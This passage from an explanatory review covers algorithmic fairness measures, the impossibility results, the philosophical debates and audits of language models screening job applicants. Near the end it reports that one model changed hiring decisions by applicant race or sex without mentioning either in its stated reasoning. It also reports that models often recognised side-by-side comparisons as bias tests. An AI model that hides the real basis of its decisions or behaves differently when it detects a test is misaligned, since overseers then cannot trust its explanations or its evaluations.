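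Precision remains unequal, as the identity requires, and the scores are usually cruder than the best available. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* adds that two groups' error rates rarely match without adjustment. When the data predict outcomes better for one group, an office usually has to worsen that group's predictions to make the error rates match.

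### How close a system can come

Nobody running a welfare office needs false positive rates to match to the last decimal. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version of their theorem, which lets each condition be off by a small proportion ε. Either the base rates then differ by at most

√ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

or the score is within that same distance of perfect, meaning that people for whom the outcome is true have an average score no further than that below 1. With a tolerance of 1 percent the bound is about 0.105, so the theorem has nothing to say about groups whose base rates are 10 points apart. With 5 percent it is 0.32, which exceeds the 20-point difference between groups A and B.

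However, the general bound is loose. If every condition allows 5 percent of slack in the two equations for groups A and B, incorrect applications must still have average scores of at least 85 percent in both groups, and few real systems predict that well.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues are much more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision each to differ between groups by up to five percentage points, and counted the combinations that the identity permits. They found many wherever base rates were less than 20 points apart. They found more when base rates were near 50 percent than when they were low, and more when precision was high.

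Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a small violation, which Kleinberg and colleagues measure in proportions and Bell and colleagues measure in percentage points. Suppose the software in the example improved to 90 percent precision and still caught 60 percent of the errors in each group. The false positive rates would fall to 2.9 and 0.7 percent, a gap well within a five-point tolerance. A person with a correct application would still be 3.9 times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, because the odds have not changed. But few people in either group would be wrongly flagged, and that may matter more to applicants than the ratio.

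Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists of people that would satisfy all three measures within their tolerances. For employment in New York, where 44 percent of women and 49 percent of men had the outcome, they found acceptable lists of every size. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where 27 percent of rural students and 9 percent of urban ones had the outcome, or for another exam with base rates of only 11 and 4 percent. Because the search used the true outcomes to pick people, the successes show only that acceptable lists exist. A model that has to predict the outcomes might never find them.

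Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for comparing rates as ratios because a gap in percentage points can hide disproportionate harm when the rates are low. Than's theorems concern other causes of disparity, which remain even when the measures do not conflict. If one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, equal average costs mean that every group bears at least the lowest cost achievable for that group. A model too simple to capture a group's pattern will serve that group badly however much data the model has. Than's theorem about learning from limited data is less convincing, because it shows only that, in the worst case, the ratio of the groups' costs averages at least one quarter, and perfect equality, a ratio of one, also satisfies that bound.

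### An unfairness budget

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced the question of whether a score violates the conditions with the question of how much it does. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, they proved that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

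Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' average outcomes among people with the same score. Each gap gets more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

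Under both Rule 1 and Rule 2, 60 percent of flagged applications and 10 percent of unflagged ones are incorrect. Using those percentages as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.12. Group A accounts for 75 percent of incorrect applications and 43.75 percent of correct ones, so the budget is 0.12 × (0.75 − 0.4375) = 0.0375. Under Rule 1, unequal error rates account for a third of the budget, and the difference between the groups in how often unflagged applications are incorrect accounts for the rest. Under Rule 2, error rates are equal and miscalibration accounts for the whole budget. Rule 3 catches fewer errors, so its predictions are less accurate and its budget is about a fifth larger.

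Institutions therefore have a good reason to work on accuracy before they adjust anything else. A fairness adjustment that doesn't change accuracy only shifts violations from one measure to another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total violation. In tests on COMPAS data, common fairness methods reduced one violation but increased another, and the total grew.

The budget is a net figure, so serious violations can cancel out, as when a score overstates one group's risk at the top of the scale and understates it at the bottom. Gaps that affect a very small group also add little to the total, however badly the system treats its members. A large budget therefore means that a system violates at least one fairness measure, but a small budget doesn't mean that it is fair.

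The close link with accuracy does not hold when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose overpayments are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 euros, and the software can detect only whether each one is above 500. It predicts 250 euros for the lower half and 750 for the upper half. Group A makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half, group B makes up the rest, and within each half the amounts do not depend on group. The average overpayment is then 700 euros in group A and 300 in group B. Although the predictions are imperfect and the averages differ, the software satisfies calibration, because each prediction is right on average for both groups, and balance, because two people with the same overpayment always get the same prediction. This is Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample with euros added.

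This case is rather special because the prediction contains no random error and jumps by 500 euros as the true amount passes 500. Elzayn and Goldin proved that the conflict returns if average predictions never change by more than the outcome does and one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome. It also returns if the office turns the amount back into a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone was overpaid by more than 700 euros.

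### When people respond to the system

All these results treat the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them change. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that a system will then judge them imperfectly. Complying costs some people more than others. A person complies if the cost is no greater than

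stakes × (chance of a favorable decision if compliant − chance if not)

The base rate, here the share of people who comply, depends on the system's error rates and on the stakes the institution attaches to its decisions. The stakes are how much better off a favorable decision leaves the person.

Penn and Patty proved that an institution can always achieve equal error rates and equal precision in this model. The institution first randomizes some decisions until the error rates match, then sets different stakes for each group until the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, so the two measures no longer conflict. In their first example, 50 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other would comply without any incentive. Attaching stakes to the decision only for the second group raises its compliance to 50 percent. The drawback is that the same decision now has different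 consequences depending on a person's group.

If complying is harder throughout one group, only unequal stakes can make compliance rates equal. Otherwise equal stakes can do so, sometimes by rewarding compliance and sometimes by penalizing it. In a second example, strong incentives raise compliance from 50 percent in one group and 16 percent in the other to 84 percent in both. In a third, the only equal stakes that equalize the rates penalize compliance, which falls from 50 and 84 percent to 16 percent in both groups.

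The model fits tax compliance better than it fits medical diagnosis or a criminal record, which no incentive can change afterward. It also assumes that people know how the system will treat them and can act on that knowledge. Someone who makes an honest mistake on a complicated form did not choose to break a rule, so raising the stakes may not make that person much more accurate.

### Why no checklist is complete

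In May 2026, Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of tests can certify a system as fair if the two groups' data differ. This includes any longer list of weaker tests that a regulator might write because the three measures conflict. Unlike the earlier results, theirs holds even when base rates are equal.

Many fairness tests compare an average between groups, such as the average number of flags. Two sets of exam marks can have the same mean and spread but different shapes, even if a hundred other statistics also match. Smola and Smola represent each test as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the difference between the groups as an arrow in that space. A system passes a test if the arrow is at right angles to the test's direction. A system can pass any finite number of tests and still have an arrow of nonzero length, in which case it will fail a test in the arrow's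 direction. The same argument applies to tests that compare only people with the same outcome, such as tests for equal error rates.

The proof's standard is very demanding, because certifying fairness in this sense requires ruling out every difference between the groups' data. The test that fails may pick up a difference that nobody has reason to care about. If a regulator can name in advance a limited family of differences that matter, such as those in the averages of 20 features and any weighted sum of them, 20 tests are enough to check them all. Each additional well-chosen test also leaves a smaller difference undetected. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after the best two tests was too small for Smola and Smola to measure.

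## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

The conflict between the three measures is a problem only if fairness requires more than one of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that it does not. He considers eleven group measures, including all those in the COMPAS dispute, and rejects ten as requirements of fairness, including equal error rates, leaving only calibration within groups.

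### Coins in two rooms

Hedden imagines a population in which each person receives a weighted coin at random. A label on the coin gives its true chance of landing heads. Each person then enters one of two rooms, also at random. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads whenever that number is above one half.

The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair system can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure.
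2. The program is perfectly fair, in the sense that it is not unfair to anyone because of the room they are in. It ignores the rooms and uses the one fact that bears on the outcome.
3. The program can violate every measure except calibration.

The third premise follows from arithmetic. In this example, each room has 20 people, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4.

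| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms and the base rates are equal, but every other measure in the table differs. The impossibility theorem can't explain these differences, because it applies only when base rates differ. They arise because the cases are clearer in room A, where most coins are strongly biased toward heads or tails. Room B's coins are all close to fair, so anyone would make more mistakes about them. Matching both error rates would require deliberately misjudging some of room A's coins.

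### Are people like coins?

One objection is that a prediction nobody acts on can't be unfair, so the example is too easy. Hedden answers that anyone who says this already grants his point that the program is fair. He also allows the predictions to have consequences. Suppose everyone whose coin is predicted to land heads spends a night in jail. People whose coins would land tails then run a 40 percent risk of being jailed needlessly in room B, compared with 30 percent in room A. But that risk comes from the coins, since the program would treat any of these people exactly as before if they moved to the other room.

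Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to treating a person's risk as if it were a known fact about that person. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to rely on what similar people did. The paper compares two ways of setting a driver's insurance premium, one based only on the driver's own record and one based also on the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. The second makes the driver pay partly for what others did. Viganò and colleagues consider this wrong unless something justifies it, such as preventing a serious harm. That justification might succeed only if the mistakes fall proportionately on different groups, which might mean equal error rates.

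This shows only that fairness could require some group measure for such predictions, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which one. Hedden's paper also has a version of the example without coins. It uses real people, a real behavior such as defaulting on a loan, and any perfectly calibrated system, possibly one trained on other people's records. Hedden assigns the people to rooms at random. The error rates may still differ between rooms, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. The objection therefore depends more on the difference between rooms and races than on the difference between people and coins.

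Hedden admits that this difference is large. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and being there has no effect on a person's coin. With thousands of people, random assignment would make the two rooms almost identical, so a large gap could arise only if something had sorted the coins. Hedden replies that one counterexample refutes a claim that something is necessary. The counterexample does refute the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups, but a critic can still make the narrower claim that fairness requires them between groups with a history like that of race.

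Anyone who makes the narrower claim needs to explain what makes the gap unfair in those cases. The usual explanations are skewed records, proxies for race, and harm to people who are already badly off. Each of these can also occur when error rates are equal, which suggests that the gap is at most a symptom of the unfairness. Hedden says that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness, and cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who looks for it in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates. If an institution errs toward caution with one group and toward leniency with another, it may care less about wrongly punishing the first. But this evidence can mislead, since the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though nobody there cares more about either room.

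Hedden points out that the consequences of errors depend on what an institution does with its predictions, and that it can often change what it does rather than change the program. He compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Software developers, however, rarely control policies such as income tax. Where no such remedy is feasible, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a program that is itself fair.

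### Calibration is not enough

Hedden gives only a short positive argument for calibration, the familiar one that a score should mean the same thing in every group. He also describes an awkward case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. Predictions are then calibrated only if they are based on the room. If he had to choose between calibration and the rule against using group membership, he would give up the rule.

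Other philosophers doubt that fairness always requires calibration. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is discriminatory in some uses of a score but not in others, depending on how the score affects people's interests. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias.

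Calibration does not guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without appearing to. It scores people only by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. Suppose the east side has 900 Black and 100 white applicants, and the west side has 100 Black and 900 white applicants. In the east, 20 percent of applicants of each race would default, compared with 10 percent in the west. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15 percent. Its scores are calibrated, yet it refuses 900 of 1,000 Black applicants and 100 of 1,000 white ones.

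Suppose income and credit history would have shown that 60 percent of the applicants of each race in the east had only a 5 percent risk. The bank has turned away 540 creditworthy Black applicants and 60 creditworthy white ones, and lost money by doing so. US banks once practiced a version of this, known as redlining, which is now illegal.

Ignoring information can also protect a favored group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical official who detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30 percent. In the example, 20 percent of both Black and white defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but gives every white defendant a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only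 Black defendants are detained. Careless developers could produce the same pattern by leaving out useful data. An auditor who sees only the scores and outcomes can't tell whether information was ignored, and would have to examine the system itself.

### What equal error rates cost

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. If a society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, its courts should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25 percent. This rule holds everyone to the same standard, but it usually produces unequal error rates because those rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

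The false positive rate can therefore change for reasons unrelated to fair treatment. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a rate of 20 percent. Police then start arresting Black residents for minor drug offenses, and the court releases 300 of these new defendants, none of whom commits a violent crime. The false positive rate falls to 100 in 800, or 12.5 percent, although the court still wrongly detains the same 100 people and the police have arrested 300 more.

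Making predictions worse can also lower a group's false positive rate. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel gave high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same average score, so that fewer were above the threshold. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants matched only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. The original scores were about equally informative for both groups. A reoffender scored higher than a non-reoffender 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent of the time among white defendants. This weakens the argument that equalizing error rates pushes institutions to collect better data, since poor data did not cause the gap.

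The 2017 paper estimated how much the fairness constraints would increase violent crime in Broward County. Using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without race as an input. For each constraint, they found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while satisfying the constraint and detaining 30 percent of defendants. They compared the results with those of a single threshold that also detained 30 percent.

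| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal selection rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, since it detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the choice difficult and say the best course is unclear. Their estimates also use arrests to measure crime, so they would overstate the drawbacks of parity if police arrested Black offenders more readily than white ones, although the researchers think this is less likely for violent crime than for minor offenses.

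Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups can lose from such constraints. If the best threshold for detention is a 25 percent risk, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates in Broward is to detain white defendants above 17 percent and Black defendants above 31 percent. (Their text swaps the two figures, but they call the white threshold too strict, so the intended order is clear.) This detains some low-risk white defendants and releases some higher-risk Black defendants, whose victims are likely to live in Black neighborhoods because most violent crime happens between people who know each other.

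Whether Black residents lose overall depends on whether detention does the same harm whoever is detained. If jailing a Black defendant does more damage to families and neighborhoods, the same reasoning could justify a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. Huq (2019), a coauthor of the 2017 paper, would judge these systems by their long-term effects on racial stratification, which the Broward estimates leave out. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that we can learn much about real outcomes from a program's statistics.

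Medical screening is a clear case, because patients and doctors want the same thing and there are enough tests for everyone. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate their risk of diabetes. A blood test is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5 percent. Among patients who have diabetes, that threshold misses 1.7 percent of white patients but less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients. Equalizing the two rates at 0.7 percent would mean testing white patients above a risk of 0.9 percent and Asian patients only above 2.5 percent. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some white patients would have a needless one.

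Parity can be wasteful even where people disagree about goals. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues consider colleges that want both a diverse class and a well-prepared one. They prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than another admissions policy could achieve.

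### Equality by serving one group worse

Withdrawing tests from Asian patients does not help white patients with diabetes. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it "leveling down" when a better-served group loses something and nobody benefits.

Suppose a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients. Of the 100 people in each group who will develop cancer, it identifies 90 of the white patients but only 70 of the Black patients. Its developers could reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which would catch 10 more cancers but lead to more needless scans. Beyond that point, further false alarms would do too much harm. The developers could then close the remaining gap of 10 cases only by reclassifying white patients as low risk until the system missed 10 more of their cancers.

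Fairness software tends to narrow the gap between groups partly by worsening results for the better-off group, because an equality constraint requires two rates to match but doesn't set their level. The software searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint, and changing decisions about borderline people reduces accuracy the least. It therefore gives better decisions to borderline people in one group and worse decisions to those in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In both, the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. A developer could easily overlook this, since standard reports show only the size of the gap.

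The leveling-down objection is strongest when making one group worse off does not benefit the other. It is weaker when an employer has ten jobs to fill, because choosing more people from one group means choosing fewer from another, which is redistribution rather than leveling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep group comparisons as a warning sign but replace the equality constraint with a minimum standard. For example, a hospital could require its system to catch at least 85 percent of cancers in every group and accept the extra scans. This can mean a lower threshold for Black patients than for white patients, which Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule normally forbids. If the system underestimates Black patients' risk, the two approaches may flag mostly the same people, because correcting the scores would also move more Black patients above the threshold. The approaches differ when the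 scores are accurate, because separate thresholds would then give a Black patient and a white patient with the same risk different care.

### How the data came to be unequal

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) proposes choosing a fairness measure according to what made the groups' data differ. Its standard is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different race or sex. Nobody can observe this directly, but Anthis and Veitch prove that, in each of three situations, a system meets the standard exactly when it satisfies one of the familiar measures.

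In the first situation, the records are wrong more often for one group. Suppose 20 percent of each group commits a crime, but police record every offender in one group and only half of those in the other, so the records show 20 and 10 percent. Because the real rates are equal, predictions not influenced by race would flag the same share of each group, so equal selection rates are the measure that fits this situation.

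In the second case, both the outcome and the group affect who gets into the data. A hospital may have laboratory results mainly for people who are ill or well-off. The share of patients who are ill then differs between rich and poor in its files, but ill patients are similar across the two groups, and so are healthy patients. Equal error rates are the fairness measure that fits this case.

In the third case, both a person's group and the information used for prediction affect who gets into the data. For example, people may have become a bank's customers partly because of their race and partly because of their finances. The racial groups in the data then differ in their finances, but people with the same finances repay equally often, whatever their race. The fairness measure that matches this case is calibration.

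Anthis and Veitch added each kind of bias in turn to census data on income. Each time, their counterfactually fair predictor satisfied the corresponding fairness measure to within half a percentage point and missed the other two by about 8 points or more. These results confirm the mathematics, but an institution using real data doesn't know which kind of bias the data contains, and it may contain several.

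The standard is also hard to define. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, to have been white. He might have had white parents but grown up in the same neighborhood, or his whole family history might have been different, and the prediction could differ between these cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suspect that no precise answer exists. They add that one prominent causal definition of fairness often permits only systems that make the same decision about everyone.

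The theorem also assumes that group membership has no effect on the real outcome. Anthis and Veitch use COMPAS as an example of outcomes being recorded unequally across groups, which would make equal selection rates the right measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel believe the groups really do differ. In their Broward data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white ones were rearrested for violent offenses, and they attribute such differences to past social and economic discrimination. If they are right, the assumption fails and the theorem can't be used to choose a measure. The arrest records can't show which view is right, because they could look the same in either case.

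## Treating like cases alike

A system can have equal error rates across groups and still treat two nearly identical people very differently, because group measures compare averages. Individual fairness requires a system to treat two people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects, a principle that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency.

### A limit on differences in treatment

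Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave the principle a precise form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). For every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between their probabilities of a yes. The distance d measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 for exactly alike to 1 for very unlike.

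Suppose Ana and Ben apply for loans. The bank expects to gain 100 euros by lending to Ana and to lose 50 euros by lending to Ben, so it would prefer to approve her and refuse him. If the distance between them is 0.2, the condition forbids this, because their chances of approval can differ by at most 20 percentage points. The bank does best by always approving Ana and approving Ben 80 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 100 − 0.8 × 50 = 60 euros.

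Deciding Ben's loan by lottery gives similar people similar chances, although they can still get different answers. A fixed threshold would usually break this condition. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If its scores were a good guide to similarity, applications at 0.559 and 0.561 would be almost identical, yet the software was certain to flag only the second.

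The formula does not determine the distance of 0.2. Suppose that distance reflects two years Ben spent out of work caring for his mother. Someone who thinks those years should not count against him would set the distance at 0, and the bank would have to give him the same chance as Ana. Someone who thinks they make him a very different borrower might set it at 1, and the bank could refuse him outright. The bank would comply with the formula in all three cases, so the moral disagreement is now about how to measure distance.

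Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining a justified measure of similarity is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, rather than trusting the company to choose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions another proposal, to have a human arbiter help define the measure, though an arbiter may share the prejudices it is supposed to keep out. For hiring, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes the obvious suggestion of comparing applicants' education and experience. But if one group had worse schools, this measure will understate how similar its members are to equally able applicants from other groups.

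A good measure of how alike two people are may need to include group membership. Dwork and colleagues imagine one culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and another that steers them into finance. An employer who treats a finance degree as a sign of talent in every applicant will miss the most talented students from the first culture. The employer has to know which culture applicants come from to judge which of them are alike.

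### When equal shares require unlike treatment

Suppose a company uses a test with two results, strong and weak, to decide which applicants to interview. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each.

| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Invitations, strong applicants only | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Invitations, 40 per group | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
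| Invitations, 60 per group | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If the company invites only strong applicants, it treats people with the same result alike but invites three times as many from A as from B. If it invites 40 from each group, a strong applicant's chance of being invited is 67 percent in A and 100 percent in B, while a weak applicant has no chance in A and a 25 percent chance in B.

No cleverer rule avoids this. Let s and w be the chances of an invitation for strong and weak applicants, whatever their group. The selection rates are equal only if

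0.6s + 0.4w = 0.2s + 0.8w

which means that s = w. The company can therefore satisfy both requirements only by ignoring the test.

Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move for the two groups to match. In the example, 40 of B's 100 applicants would have to move from weak to strong. If the distance between a weak and a strong applicant is 0.25, the gap can be at most 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points. If that distance is 1, the gap can be as large as 40 points.

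For institutions that want equal shares anyway, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action". It keeps the condition within each group but relaxes it between groups, while matching people across groups as closely as possible. In the example, this can produce the last row of the table, where all strong applicants and half of B's weak ones get an invitation. Only weak applicants are then treated differently because of their group.

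*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 works that address both kinds of fairness. It reports that the two still conflict when a developer relaxes both requirements, so the developer has to choose how much of each to give up. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to make that choice. The evidence is also narrow, since 13 of the 16 works used at least one of the same three datasets: census incomes, German credit records and COMPAS.

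Some of the researchers whose work they reviewed doubt that the conflict is inevitable and suspect that it sometimes comes from biased data. In the interview example, suppose 40 of B's 80 weak applicants did badly only because the test was in their second language. Then each group really has 60 strong applicants, and a company that could identify them would treat like cases alike by inviting all 60 from each group. The conflict would remain if the test were accurate.

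### Imagining the same person in another group

Counterfactual fairness, the standard that Anthis and Veitch used, also starts from a single person. Kusner and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). For someone in group a with data x, they require that

P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | x, a)

where Ŷ(b) is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group b. To calculate it, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. The analyst first uses the person's actual data to infer background facts that group membership did not cause, then changes the group and recalculates everything that the group affects.

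Suppose a law school admits anyone who scores at least 72 on a test. Majority applicants all receive coaching that adds five points, and minority applicants receive none. Minh, a minority applicant, scores 70. If he had belonged to the majority, he would have scored 75 and been admitted, so the rule is counterfactually unfair to him. Changing the ethnicity on his form would not reveal this, because the school never looks at that entry. The school could make the rule counterfactually fair by subtracting five points from coached applicants' scores and then applying one threshold to everyone.

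This can contradict individual fairness. If we measure similarity by test scores, Minh is most like a majority applicant who also scored 70, but on the causal account he is most like one who scored 75.

If ability is distributed in the same way in both groups, the corrected rule also admits the same share of each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are close in general. A rule can meet one requirement but not the other when group membership affects who gets into the data, as in two of the three situations that Anthis and Veitch describe.

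The law school example is easy because ethnicity changes only one thing, the coaching. In reality, Minh's ethnicity may have influenced where his parents could live, which school he attended and whether he considered law at all. Kasirzadeh and Smart object in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that the test assumes a person's other characteristics stay the same. They also object that someone must first choose which imaginary world to compare with the real one. An analyst who changes only the coaching may miss most of the disadvantage, but if the analyst changes Minh's whole upbringing, the person in the comparison may no longer be Minh.

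One response is to separate the ways a protected attribute can affect a decision. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used 60,800 résumés to distinguish the effect that runs through job qualifications from the effect that runs through proxies. They tested eight models and found patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons had hidden. An employer can more easily defend the effect that runs through qualifications, but people will disagree about whether it is fair if discrimination kept some applicants from getting those qualifications.

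### Swapping names on a résumé

A language model that screens applicants may answer only yes or no, without a score, and nobody may learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. In that case, an auditor can't calculate error rates or calibration, but can submit the same résumé under different names and compare the answers.

Economists have long tested employers by changing the names on job applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers sent out over 83,000 applications, and employers contacted applicants with typically Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than the others. This method is simpler than a test of counterfactual fairness because it changes only the name on the form and nothing else about the person's life. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that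 names also suggest social class, so an effect of the name may not be an effect of race alone.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models each assess 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, invited applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favored women.

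Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but the older generation consists of a single model. The gaps are also small compared with how often the models gave both applicants the same answer, which even GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 94 percent of pairs.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps when the task was more realistic. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then kept the instruction but added the name, location and workplace culture of a company such as Meta. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black applicants at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white applicants. Across all the models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently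 favored Black and female applicants. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap in one test, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 percent. The explanations did not help detect it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and never mentioned either in its reasoning. Removing names would not have been enough, since models also favored applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

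Karvonen and Marks had more success when they altered the models' internal activity. They found the patterns in that activity that distinguish Black from white and male from female applicants, then set them to the midpoint for every applicant. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually less than 1. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not offer. The developers have since replaced the three commercial models, so the reported gap sizes may be out of date. But a short test can miss bias, which is still a good reason to test a model with the prompt an employer will use.

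### Why the audits disagree

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI and Google have already released successors to the GPT and Gemini models tested.

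The order of the list affected rankings at least as much as the names did. Candidates at the top of the list gained an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four. In standardized terms, this was about twice the largest group effect, although the difference could be due to chance. When models were asked the purpose of a side-by-side comparison of identical applications, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, compared with only 2 percent when the applications varied in quality. The comparisons with varied applications showed no significant group differences either, so the good results probably don't depend on the models detecting the test.

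Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with short prompts, but bias returned when they added company details. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without those details, so their results do not refute that finding. Their data also could not rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

The direction of bias can depend on what an auditor asks for. Keita and colleagues created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to suggest a salary. All five suggested higher salaries for men, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent on average. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers separated the effect of this wording from that of a man's name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect,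 they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

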